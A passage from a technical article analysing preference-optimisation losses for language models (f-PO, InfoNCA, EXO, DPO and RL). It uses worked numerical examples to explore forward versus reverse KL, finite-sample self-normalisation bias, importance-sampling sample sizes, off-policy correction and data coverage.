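Han and colleagues start from a general f-divergence between the policy and the target and rewrite it as an average over μ:

E_π*[f(π_θ/π*)] = E_μ[(π*/μ) f(π_θ/π*)].

Self-normalising over K samples turns this into the f-PO loss, Σ_i q_i f(p_i/q_i). The f-PO paper proves that this loss has the right optimum using the fact that a convex function lies on or above its tangent. Since f(1) = 0, the tangent at t = 1 gives f(t) ≥ f′(1)(t−1). Setting t = p_i/q_i and averaging with weights q_i makes the right-hand side zero, because p and q both sum to one. The loss is therefore never negative, and since f is strictly convex around 1, it is zero only when p = q. This holds for every f in the family, so each of these losses leads a flexible policy to π*.

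Han and colleagues then replace the sample sums with their limits, as Ji and colleagues did, and recover the full f-divergence as K → ∞. They therefore call the objective "unbiased", but it is unbiased only in the limit. Within this family, the α-divergence gives a loss that moves continuously from EXO's as α approaches 0 to InfoNCA's as α approaches 1. Jeffrey's divergence gives the sum of the two losses.

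The paper's reversed naming is not quite consistent. The appendix that derives EXO calls KL(π_θ||π*) "forward KL", but the loss in the same derivation has the subscript "RKL".

### The penalty and the fit

Two papers may also disagree about whether DPO is "forward" or "reverse" because the penalty in J is a reverse KL to μ, not to the target. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) associates DPO with reverse KL because of this penalty, and Ji and colleagues associate it with forward KL because of the fit, so the two descriptions are compatible.

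Changing the penalty changes the destination, even for a fully flexible policy. Take three responses A, B and C that are equally likely under μ, with rewards log 6, 0 and log 3 and β = 1. The usual penalty gives a target of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the penalty β KL(μ||π_θ) instead gives

π(y) = β μ(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For these three responses the result is 0.593, 0.142 and 0.266. The change from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 is modest here, but it comes from a different family of distributions. They also prove that maximising reward with this penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. A "forward KL penalty" and "forward KL fitting" are therefore different procedures.

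*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extends DPO to other penalties. If the penalty is an f-divergence from μ, the reward equals β f′(π*/μ) plus a constant. For the usual reverse KL penalty, f′(π*/μ) is the log ratio log(π*/μ) plus one. For the forward KL penalty, it is −μ/π*. Changing the penalty therefore changes the policy score, whereas f-PO keeps the score and changes how the loss compares p with q.

A forward KL penalty does not guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best strategy gets at least 1−ε of the probability once its reward leads all others by β(1−ν)/ε, where ν is its probability under the reference. If two strategies start out equally likely, a lead of 50β is enough to give the better one 99%. Under the usual reverse KL penalty, a lead of about 4.6β is enough, so the forward penalty makes collapse much harder but still possible.

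Researchers disagree about why RL reduces the variety of a model's answers. Li, Li and colleagues blame the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. But their derivation treats GRPO as the case where the temperature goes to zero, which makes the target a single best response, and forward KL to that target would have the same optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target itself. For a flexible policy they seem to be right, because the direction of the KL can change the final policy only if the policy can't match the target.

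### When the policy cannot reach the target

The three responses can show how much the direction matters in that case. The target is still 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for A, B and C, but the policy's probabilities must now be proportional to exp(u), 1 and exp(−u). This is the family from Gopalan and colleagues' example with the last two responses swapped. B's probability lies between those of A and C for every u, but the target gives B the lowest probability, so no value of u fits.

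| Policy | u | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | none | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.201 | 0.241 |
| Forward optimum | 0.47 | 0.495 | 0.310 | 0.195 | 0.132 | 0.172 |
| Reverse optimum | 0.67 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.166 |

These optima are over all responses, and candidate sets of two would give different ones. At the forward optimum, the gap between A and C, 0.495 − 0.195, equals the target's gap of 0.3. The reverse optimum puts less probability on C and more on A. Jeffreys divergence has its optimum between the two, at u = 0.53. Full Plackett–Luce rankings of a very large candidate set lead to u = 0.28, which is further from the reverse optimum than the forward optimum is. This happens because the later choices in a ranking put more weight on ranking C above B, which requires a lower u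 in this family.

J falls short of its maximum by β times the reverse KL, so the reverse optimum is also the best restricted policy for the RL objective. Its advantage is small in this example, where J is 1.038 at the reverse optimum, 1.032 at the forward optimum and 1.204 at the unrestricted target. The restriction lowers J by 0.166, and minimising the forward KL instead of the reverse lowers it by another 0.006. Both restricted policies still produce B about three times as often as the target does, and more often than they produce C, which has a higher reward.

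At u = 0, the slope of the forward KL is −0.30 and that of the reverse KL is −0.23. With the same small step size, minimising the forward KL therefore moves the policy away from μ faster at first, even though its optimum is closer to μ. Comparing two short training runs could easily give the false impression that the forward KL's optimum is farther from μ.

"Mode seeking" is also a loose description of the reverse optimum. *CoDMD* (2026), on video generation, gives a case where the label is exact. If the target is a mixture of components that don't overlap and the policy can cover only one of them, the reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that component's weight, with no separate penalty for leaving out the rest. The minimum is therefore at the component with the largest weight. In the A, B and C example, a policy that always answers A would have a reverse KL of −log 0.6, or 0.51, about three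 times the value at u = 0.67. Minimising reverse KL can leave out modes, but it won't do so when the policy family includes a better fit that covers them.

Whether this applies to a large language model depends on how restricted the model is. GX-Chen and colleagues list foundation models among the flexible families, for which either direction can come close to the target. Ji and colleagues disagree, citing a proof by Lin and colleagues (2021) that models which generate one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of π*'s general form. Matching π* is difficult because it is defined over whole responses. The model must choose its first token in proportion to the token's probability under μ times the average of exp(r/β) over all continuations. On a hard puzzle, a finished answer may be easy to check, but the first token's probabilities must already reflect which openings lead to a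 correct answer.

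## What error does a finite number of responses introduce?

Ji and colleagues prove their theorems for the limit where K, the number of responses per prompt, goes to infinity, but the main InfoNCA experiments use four. A small K doesn't change the optimum of a fully flexible policy, but it does shift the optimum of a restricted one. It also changes the gradient during training.

### Two responses are enough for a flexible policy

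Fix a prompt and consider every candidate set S that the reference policy μ can produce. Leaving out the label entropy, which training can't change, the average loss is

L = Σ_S P(S) D(S),

where P(S) is the probability of drawing the set and D(S) is the divergence between the two softmaxes on it, in either direction. No D(S) can be negative, and the target policy π* makes all of them zero. The minimum of L is therefore zero, and a policy reaches it only if p = q on every set that has a positive probability.

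If K is at least 2, any two responses that μ can produce appear together in some possible set. If the two softmaxes agree on every set, they therefore fix all the score differences, and π* is the only policy with those differences, as shown earlier. Chen and colleagues state this result for InfoNCA with any K above 1. With K = 1, both softmaxes equal 1 for every policy, so the loss contains no information.

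The proof's assumptions are stronger than necessary. Two responses don't have to appear in the same set if a chain of overlapping sets connects them, because score differences add up along the chain. Any model can supply the candidates, provided that they cover all the responses. A single set of four responses per prompt, as in Chen and colleagues' dataset, fixes only three score differences, and the rest depend on generalisation.

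### What the reward softmax averages to

The reward softmax alone is a biased approximation of the target. Let β_π = 1 and β_r = β. Suppose a developer draws K responses from μ and picks one at random with probabilities q, and let π_K be the distribution of the chosen response. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes this procedure to improve responses without training. At zero temperature, it becomes best-of-n sampling, which always returns the response with the highest reward of the K.

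Write v = π*/μ, as in the derivation of EXO. A response y can sit in any of the K positions with equal probability, so

π_K(y) = K μ(y) E[v(y) / (v(y) + v(y₂) + … + v(y_K))],

where y₂, …, y_K are the other candidates. The fraction is never more than 1, so π_K(y) is never more than K μ(y). Selection from two responses can at most double a response's probability, however good it is. If the target makes a response a hundred times as likely as μ does, π_K cannot match it with fewer than a hundred candidates.

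Consider a prompt with only two possible responses. The good one has probability 0.1 under μ and exp(r/β) = 9, and the bad one has probability 0.9 and exp(r/β) = 1. Then Z is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and the target gives the good response a probability of 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. With K = 2, both candidates are good 1% of the time, and exactly one is good 18% of the time. In the second case the good response's label is 0.9, so π₂ gives it 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.172. The same calculation for larger sets gives

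| K | Good response under π_K | KL(π* \|\| π_K) | Sets with both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.281 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.266 | 0.124 | 34% |
| 8 | 0.359 | 0.041 | 57% |
| 16 | 0.426 | 0.011 | 81% |
| Target | 0.500 | 0 | |

The loss determines whether this bias reaches the trained policy. The simplest way to use the labels is weighted supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes −Σ_i q_i log π_θ(y_i|x). Averaged over candidate sets, this loss is −Σ_y π_K(y) log π_θ(y|x), which is lowest at π_θ = π_K. With pairs, the policy would converge to a probability of 0.172, and more data would not bring it closer to 0.5. NCA also leads to π_K when β_π = 1.

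InfoNCA has log p_i in place of log π_θ(y_i|x), and this removes the bias. With K = 2, only mixed pairs matter, because two identical responses always have p = q. In a mixed pair, the labels are 0.9 and 0.1, so the optimum requires

(π_θ(good)/0.1) / (π_θ(bad)/0.9) = 9.

The two probabilities must then be equal, and the policy reaches 0.5. EXO has the same optimum.

The bias disappears because it affects both softmaxes. Averaging the policy softmax over candidate sets gives a distribution built from π_θ in the same way that π_K is built from π*, not π_θ itself. If π_θ = π*, both averages put 0.172 on the good response. Fine-tuning on the labels alone keeps the bias because it compares a distorted target with an undistorted policy.

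### How fast the bias shrinks

Many quantities that a developer might estimate from a candidate set have the form Σ_i q_i f(y_i), a self-normalised estimate of F = E_π*[f]. Choosing f to be 1 for the good response and 0 for the bad one gives the probability in the table. To find the bias, write the estimate as A/B, where A is the average of v_i f(y_i) over the K candidates and B is the average of v_i. Under μ, A has mean F and B has mean 1. The error is

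A/B − F = (A − FB)/B ≈ (A − FB)(1 − (B − 1)).

The approximation replaces 1/B with the first two terms of its expansion around B = 1. Since A − FB has mean zero, only its product with B − 1 survives in the average. Both are averages over the same K independent responses, so the mean of their product is 1/K times the covariance for a single response:

bias ≈ −(1/K) E_μ[v²(f − F)].

In the example, v is 5 for the good response and 5/9 for the bad one. The expectation is 0.1 × 25 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.309 × 0.5 = 1.111, so the bias is about −1.111/K. At K = 8, this formula gives a probability of 0.361, and the exact value is 0.359. They are this close partly by luck, because the next terms in the expansion nearly cancel at K = 8. At K = 16, the formula gives 0.431, and the exact value is 0.426. At K = 2, the formula gives a negative probability.

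The estimate is biased towards μ because v is squared in the formula. When a response with a large v is sampled, it increases the sum in its own denominator, which lowers its share.

For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the reward lost by sampling only K responses. If V is the largest value of v, the mean reward under π_K is lower than the mean under π* by a fraction of at most (V − 1)/(V − 1 + K). If the good response scores 1 and the bad one 0, and the temperature is chosen to keep the same weights, the bounds are 67%, 50% and 33% for K = 2, 4 and 8. The actual shortfalls are 66%, 47% and 28%, so the bound is fairly tight in this example.

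The paper also proves that

KL(π* || π_K) ≤ log(1 + χ²/K),

where χ² is the variance of v under μ, also called the chi-squared divergence of π* from μ. This bound shrinks like 1/K. The paper goes further and says that the rate cannot be improved, which is wrong. Its supporting example has two possible responses, like the one above, but the calculation leaves out a term of order 1/K in the probabilities. If each probability is off by an amount of order 1/K, the first-order effects on the KL divergence cancel, because the errors sum to zero. What remains is of order 1/K². In the table, doubling K from 8 to 16 divides the divergence by almost four, where a 1/K rate would only halve it.

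### The restricted policy again

The two softmaxes cancel completely only if the policy can match the target on every candidate set. It cannot do so in the earlier three-response example, where the target is 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for A, B and C, the reference is uniform, and the policy's probabilities must be proportional to exp(u), 1 and exp(−u).

With K = 2, there are three informative pairs, all equally likely. The target requires score margins of log 6 for A over B, log 2 for A over C, and −log 3 for B over C. The policy can offer only u, 2u and u. For the forward divergence, setting the gradient to zero gives

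σ(u) + σ(2u) = 1.220,

and so u = 0.30. For the reverse divergence, the derivative found for pairwise EXO gives

[σ(u)σ(−u) + 2σ(2u)σ(−2u)](2u − log 2) = 0.

The bracket is always positive, so u is exactly (log 2)/2, or about 0.35. The next table adds K = 4 and gives the value of the RL objective J at each optimum.

| Responses per set | Forward optimum u | Reverse optimum u | J, forward | J, reverse |
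|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.017 | 1.022 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.026 | 1.031 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.032 | 1.038 |

Both optima move towards the reference policy, which has u = 0, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. In this example, the number of responses matters more than the direction of the divergence: reverse KL on pairs gives a lower J than forward KL on sets of four. A developer who compared the two directions using pairs would see little difference and could wrongly conclude that the direction never matters.

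More than half of the forward optimum's shift comes from replacing Z with its estimate. InfoNCA's exact loss would weight each pair by the sum of its two values of exp(r/β), which is 7 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 4 for B and C. With these weights, the forward optimum on pairs is 0.40. The practical loss weights all three pairs equally, which gives the pair of B and C more influence than it would have under the exact loss. This lowers the optimal u, because the target gives C a higher probability than B, while any positive u ranks B above C.

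### The first gradient step

At the start of training, the policy equals μ and the policy softmax is uniform. InfoNCA's average gradient with respect to the parameters is then

−Σ_y (π_K(y) − μ(y)) ∇log π_θ(y|x),

so the first step moves the policy from μ towards π_K. As K grows, this becomes a step towards π*. In the two-response example, π_K − μ for the good response is 0.072 at K = 2, compared with 0.4 in the limit, so the average step is less than a fifth of its large-K size. With more than two possible responses, the direction generally changes too, since the cap on π_K affects rare, very good responses most.

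EXO does better at the first step. Its gradient weights each response in proportion to its reward minus the candidates' mean reward. Averaged over candidate sets, this gradient is exactly (1 − 1/K) times the large-K gradient, so its direction is right for any K of at least 2, and its size is half the large-K value when K is 2. After that step, the policy softmax is no longer uniform, and EXO's gradient has a bias of order 1/K in both size and direction.

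The difference is large enough to change which loss starts with the steeper slope. In the A, B and C example with all responses, the forward KL starts steeper, with a slope of −0.30 against −0.23 for the reverse KL. With pairs, the reverse KL starts steeper, at −0.116 against −0.098 for the forward KL.

### Bias and variance

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over unlimited candidate sets of size K. Variance is the scatter from having a limited number of sets. Adding sets reduces only the variance, while enlarging them usually reduces both.

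If the developer in the two-response example knew Z, the average of v_i f(y_i) would be an unbiased estimate of the good response's target probability. With K = 2, this estimate is 0 for 81% of pairs, 2.5 for 18% and 5 for 1%, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.06. The self-normalised estimate is 0, 0.9 and 1 for the same pairs, with a mean of 0.172 and a standard deviation of 0.36. For a single pair, the self-normalised estimate is biased but has less than half the root-mean-square error of the unbiased one. Averaging over ten pairs reverses the order, because it reduces the scatter of both estimates but not the bias of 0.328. A training run averages over many thousands of sets, so the bias can dominate the final result even though it may look harmless in one set.

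When the policy is flexible and the rewards are exact, sampling noise in the InfoNCA and EXO gradients fades as the policy approaches π*. At π*, p equals q on every set of responses, so each set's gradient is zero. In weighted fine-tuning, the gradients at the optimum average to zero, but individual sets still push the policy in different directions. The same is true of InfoNCA and EXO when the policy is too restricted to fit every set.

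Variance also depends on how many sets contain a useful comparison. In the two-response example, 82% of pairs are identical responses and produce no gradient. Consistency at K = 2 means the remaining 18% are sufficient in the long run, but a developer with a fixed number of prompts may prefer larger sets.

### Effective sample size

When one response takes most of the reward softmax, K weighted responses carry less information than K equal ones. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

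K_eff = 1 / Σ_i q_i².

It equals K if all the labels are the same and 1 if one response has the whole label. In the earlier example with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, it is 3.1 at a temperature of 2, 2.1 at a temperature of 1, and 1.3 at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.1 it is barely above 1.

For large K, the effective sample size is close to K/(1 + χ²). *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) gives a corresponding error bound: if f never differs from its target mean by more than δ, the variance of a self-normalised estimate is approximately at most δ²(1 + χ²)/K. In the two-response example, 1 + χ² is 2.78, so eight candidates are equivalent to about three samples from the target.

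The effective number of responses can fall to about one. Domke had a language model write 1,024 statistical models for an opinion-polling problem and weighted each by how well it explained the data. Of the 568 that ran successfully, one received essentially all the weight.

An effective sample size computed from the candidates cannot account for responses that μ did not produce. In the two-response example, 43% of sets of eight contain only bad responses. Their labels are all equal, so K_eff is 8, the best possible value, even though these sets provide no information about the good response. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn that variance estimated from the sample is an unreliable test of convergence for this kind of estimate.

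### Why low temperatures need more samples

Chatterjee and Diaconis work out how many samples are enough. In the notation used here, estimating averages under π* from samples of μ takes roughly

exp(KL(π* || μ))

samples. Their theorems show that this number is both sufficient and necessary, up to a margin that depends on s, the typical variation of log v among responses from π*. A sample of size exp(KL + O(s)) is enough, and one of size exp(KL − O(s)) is too small. The result covers self-normalised estimates as well as those that use the exact Z.

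In the proof that fewer samples are not enough, the method fails because a sample that is much too small almost certainly contains only responses with low v. The self-normalised weights still sum to one, so the estimate assigns all of the target's probability to the kinds of response that μ commonly produces. The same failure occurs on a smaller scale when all eight responses in a set are bad.

Lowering β moves π* away from μ and so raises the required number of responses. If the rewards of μ's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then KL(π* || μ) = 1/(2β²) and 1 + χ² = exp(1/β²).

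| β | KL(π* \|\| μ) | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 3,000 | 8.9 million |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Halving β quadruples the divergence and raises the required sample size to the fourth power. The thresholds are approximate. At β = 0.25, s is 4, so the margin runs from tens of samples to more than a hundred thousand. Four or eight responses are still clearly too few at that β to reproduce the gradients in Ji and colleagues' theorems.

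The last column shows why the choice of measure matters. Effective sample size depends on χ², which a few very large values of v can dominate. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) never exceeds 1 + χ² but can fall arbitrarily far below it. In one of the paper's cases, the mean squared error is infinite even though the KL divergence is finite. Chatterjee and Diaconis conclude that choosing the sample size by variance often leads to many more samples than good performance requires. However, one of the two error terms in their own guarantee shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. They say they did not try to find the best possible error bounds.

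The probabilities of rare responses are even harder to estimate. The number of samples needed to estimate a small probability under π* to within a given percentage depends on the divergence between μ and the target restricted to that event. For a single response y, this divergence is log(1/μ(y)), so about 1/μ(y) samples are needed, which is roughly how many draws it takes for y to appear once. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) fills a gap in this theory by giving a necessary and sufficient condition for such estimates to converge.

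*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that, instead of drawing more samples, one can temper the target to bring it closer to the distribution that supplies them. Softmax matching allows this without changing the final optimum, provided that the product β_π β_r stays the same. For example, a developer who wants β = 0.05 can set β_r = 1 and β_π = 0.05, which under the normal-reward assumption reduces the required number of responses from exp(200) to 1.6. However, the loss then measures how well the tempered policy fits, so when the policy is restricted, a small sampling error may come with a large error in the objective.

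Longer responses require more samples. If a response consists of independent parts and its reward is the sum of their rewards, the KL divergence is also a sum over the parts, and the required number of samples is a product over them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* finds that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parts when selecting among whole sequences, but not when selecting each part separately. Separate selection needs a reward for every part, though, and real rewards can rarely be divided this way.

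*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to generate text that must satisfy constraints. Its method reweights unfinished responses and concentrates on the promising ones. It did better than methods that checked only finished responses, with five to ten times fewer samples.

These numbers show how large K must be for a candidate set to approximate the full distribution, and therefore for the large-K theorems to describe actual gradients and the optimum of a restricted policy. Consistency does not require K to be this large, since a flexible policy trained on pairs still has π* as its optimum at β = 0.1.

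### How far the starting loss can mislead

Before training, when p is uniform, InfoNCA's divergence on a candidate set is

D̂_K = Σ_i q_i log(K q_i) = log K − H(q).

Statisticians already use this quantity as an estimate of KL(π* || μ), because it converges to that divergence as K grows and requires no knowledge of Z. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove two facts about it at finite K, assuming only that π* and μ can produce the same responses and that the divergence between them is finite. (They cover any target and sampling distribution, so for β_r different from β, the target at β_r takes the place of π*.)

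Their first theorem limits how much the estimate can overshoot on average:

E[D̂_K] < KL(π* || μ) + log 2, for every K.

The proof splits the joint divergence from ordinary sampling into one part from the chosen response and one from the K − 1 others. Given the others, the chosen response contributes at most KL(π* || μ), because the others' weights in the denominator reduce the differences among its possible weights. The others contribute at most log(2K/(K + 1)), which is about 0.29 for pairs and approaches log 2 (about 0.69) as K grows. A numerical search suggests the true maximum overshoot is nearer 0.15.

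The second theorem concerns the policy that results from soft best-of-K sampling:

KL(π_K || μ) ≤ min(E[D̂_K], KL(π* || μ)).

So for any K, π_K is no further from the reference μ than the target π* is. In the two-response example with K = 8, KL(π_K || μ) is 0.242, E[D̂_K] is 0.307, and KL(π* || μ) is 0.511. An earlier bound, which uses only K and the range of the rewards, gives 1.50. It is much looser because it does not depend on how often μ produces good responses.

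Developers who sample from π_K directly and want to certify how far it strays from μ can average D̂_K over several candidate sets instead of computing π_K. In Phan and colleagues' simulations, 16 sets were enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 gave an average very close to the true expectation. The theorems do not bound the distance between a trained policy and π*, or the error in InfoNCA's gradient.

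They also limit only overestimates. D̂_K can never exceed log K, so it can fall far below the true divergence. With normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, the target is 50 nats from the reference (a nat is the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural), but the estimate from four responses is at most log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. A low starting loss is therefore not evidence that the target is close to μ or that K is large enough.

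## What changes when the responses do not come from the reference model?

The large-K theorems assume that the candidates come from the reference policy μ, but in many datasets they don't. For example, Chen and colleagues prove their InfoNCA theorem for candidates from μ but train on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts in which various language models wrote the four responses to each prompt. Let ν be the distribution that the candidates actually come from.

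### The same optimum, a different divergence

The earlier argument about score differences applies to candidates from any model, so the optimum for a fully flexible policy is unchanged on responses that ν can produce. The loss contains no information about responses that ν never produces, so it does not determine their total probability.

The choice of ν matters when the policy is restricted. With β_π = 1 and β_r = β, the reward softmax comes to represent a distribution proportional to ν π*/μ as K grows, and the policy softmax one proportional to ν π_θ/μ. InfoNCA then minimises the forward KL between these ν-weighted distributions, and EXO minimises the reverse KL. The two distributions equal π* and π_θ only when ν = μ.

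Consider again the prompt with a good response, which has probability 0.1 under μ and exp(r/β) = 9, and a bad one with probability 0.9 and exp(r/β) = 1. The target policy gives the good response a probability of 0.5. If ν produces each response half the time, the ν-weighted target is

0.5 × 9 / (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9.

A policy with the correct probability of 0.5 also has a ν-weighted probability of 0.9, so both losses still lead a flexible policy to 0.5. Weighted supervised fine-tuning uses only the labels, and with many candidates it would lead the policy to 0.9.

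A restricted policy can end up worse than it was before training. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the target is 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, μ is uniform, and the policy's probabilities must be proportional to exp(u), 1 and exp(−u). With unlimited candidates from μ, the forward optimum is u = 0.47, which gives A a probability of 0.495. Suppose instead that the candidates come from ν, which produces A only 5% of the time and B and C equally often otherwise. The optimum is then u = −0.26, so training lowers A's probability from 0.333 to 0.251 and the RL objective J from 0.963 to 0.892. This happens even with perfect rewards, because most of the loss now comes from B and C, and this policy can make C more likely than B only by making A less likely.

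### Correcting both softmaxes

If ν is known, the remedy is to add log(μ/ν) to the exponent, or logit, of every candidate in both softmaxes:

q_i ∝ exp(r_i/β_r + log(μ(y_i|x)/ν(y_i|x))),
p_i ∝ exp(s_i + log(μ(y_i|x)/ν(y_i|x))).

With many candidates, the factor μ/ν cancels the effect of sampling from ν and restores the original divergence. In the two-response example, it multiplies the good response's weight by 0.2 and the bad one's by 1.8, so both weights become 1.8. This restores the target of 0.5. In the three-response example, the optimum returns to u = 0.47.

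Correcting only one softmax is worse than correcting neither. If the developer corrects only the labels, each response in a mixed pair has a label of 0.5, and the uncorrected policy softmax matches this only when π_θ = μ, so the good response's probability stays at 0.1. If the developer corrects only the policy softmax, that probability ends up at 0.9.

Retrieval systems use a similar correction, called the logQ correction. They choose among very large numbers of items, so they train on a sample and subtract the log of each item's sampling probability from its logit. *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (2025) modifies this because the positive item, the one the model should retrieve, is always included rather than drawn at random. An alignment dataset that always includes one human-written answer would need a similar adjustment.

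If ν is a poor match for π*, the correction gives some candidates much more weight than others, which lowers the effective sample size. But a good ν can be better than μ, because the number of responses needed depends on KL(π* || ν) instead of KL(π* || μ), by the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis. In the two-response example, ν happens to equal π*, so the corrected weights are all the same. Half of all pairs from ν contain both responses, compared with 18% of pairs from μ.

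### Why ν is often unknown

If the responses come from a mixture of models, computing ν for a response requires its probability under every model in the mixture, because any of them could have produced it. Some of the models may be available only through services that don't provide these probabilities. Sampling settings such as temperature also change ν, as does any filtering of the responses afterwards. For human-written answers, there is no model of ν.

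Ji and colleagues acknowledge that an "unknown distribution" generates preference data. When they have no separate fine-tuning data, they train the reference policy μ on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the data. This only partly solves the problem, because the chosen responses do not represent all the candidates. The training also changes the target policy, which is proportional to μ.

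The problem is easier when one model generates all the responses and the developer keeps a copy of it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weights to retrain the reward model as the policy moves away from the model that wrote the training responses. The weights are ratios of probabilities under two known policies, so retraining needs no new responses or labels.

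### Candidates from the current policy

The current policy is another sampler with known probabilities. Let ν be a frozen copy of π_θ, and again take β_π = 1 and β_r = β. The corrected policy logit is

log(π_θ/μ) + log(μ/ν) = log(π_θ/ν),

which is zero for every candidate until the next update, so p_k = 1/K. The corrected reward logit is

a_k = r_k/β − log(π_θ(y_k|x)/μ(y_k|x)),

the penalised reward that appeared in EXO's gradient earlier. Substituting both into that gradient gives

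∂L/∂s_k = −(1/K)(a_k − ā),

where ā is the average of a over the K candidates. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is therefore

ĝ = −(1/K) Σ_k (a_k − ā) ∇log π_θ(y_k|x).

This is a policy gradient, the basic update in RL for language models, with the group average ā subtracted from each penalised reward as a baseline.

To compare it with the exact gradient, differentiate the reverse KL over all responses:

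∇KL(π_θ || π*) = −E[a(y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)],

with the expectation over responses from π_θ. Differentiation also produces terms with log Z(x) and a constant, but these multiply Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. *PILAF* (2025) writes out the same cancellation.

In the group estimate, the baseline ā contains each response's own penalised reward, divided by K. The other K − 1 rewards in the baseline are independent of that response, so their products with ∇log π_θ(y_k|x) average to zero. What remains is

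E[ĝ] = (1 − 1/K) ∇KL(π_θ || π*) = ((K − 1)/K) ∇KL(π_θ || π*).

The direction is exactly right, and a developer can remove the factor by computing each response's baseline from the other K − 1 responses or by using a larger step size.

As shown earlier, EXO's first step has the same factor because π_θ equals μ before training, so candidates from μ are also candidates from the current policy. If training continues with candidates from μ, the direction becomes biased as the policy moves away from μ.

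Suppose training has brought A, B and C to probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and their logits can move independently. The table compares the exact gradient with EXO's average gradient on pairs.

| Response | Exact gradient | Pairs from the policy, corrected | Pairs from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.137 | −0.069 | −0.054 |
| B | 0.206 | 0.103 | 0.115 |
| C | −0.069 | −0.034 | −0.061 |

The exact gradient raises A's logit twice as fast as C's. Pairs from the current policy keep that ratio, but pairs from μ raise C's logit slightly faster than A's.

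Sampling from the current policy doesn't do the same for InfoNCA. Its gradient for each score becomes 1/K − q_k, where q is the softmax of the penalised rewards a_k, and the sum in the denominator of that softmax still causes a self-normalisation bias at finite K. For EXO with β_π below 1, the candidates would have to come from the tempered policy to give the same result.

The drawback is that the developer must generate and score new responses as the policy changes, which is much of the work of RL. EXO with fixed candidates avoids this work, but it depends on how well those candidates cover the responses the policy comes to favour.

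### What fixed data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the coverage that DPO and RL need. Its strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ≤ C for every response and every policy considered. If the policy can be any distribution, it can put all its probability on one response, so μ must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. With the 10^1000 possible responses counted earlier, C would be at least 10^1000.

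Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall in J is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the rewards implied by the policy scores, measured on responses from μ. Without global coverage, a policy can have a small ε and still be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose μ produces only two of three possible responses, and a policy's implied rewards for those two are both 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, this moves 9.5% of the total probability from those two responses to the third. Because μ never produces the third response, the KL penalty is infinite and J is −∞.

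Song, Swamy and colleagues prove such failures for DPO and one related method, and conjecture that they extend to other methods that compare fixed responses. InfoNCA and EXO do fail this way, because adding the same amount to every sampled response's score doesn't change either loss. The infinite penalty is somewhat artificial, since a language model with a softmax output gives every response some probability, but the penalty can still be very large.

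RL needs less coverage because it measures the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy itself. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the optimised policy satisfies KL(π_θ || μ) ≤ 2R/β, so μ only has to cover policies within that bound. The guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but it can still be weak. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the bound is 40 nats. By the paper's estimate, a response with probability 0.5 under such a policy could be about e^80 times as likely as under μ.

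The paper also tests a compromise called HyPO, which trains on fixed preference pairs with the DPO loss. It adds a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, while the divergence from μ fell from 69 to 49. RL still had a higher win rate.

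Missing coverage need not be harmful if the model generalises correctly. Song, Swamy and colleagues give an example with three responses whose log-probabilities must be evenly spaced, in which the data omit the best response. Suppose all three start at one third, and training on the other two raises the log ratio of the better one over the worse by 1. The probabilities become 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, from worst to best. The response preferred in the data has become less likely, but the lost probability has gone to the missing response, which is better. But if the missing response were the worst of the three, the same training would have raised its probability just as much.

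### Reweighting fixed preference pairs

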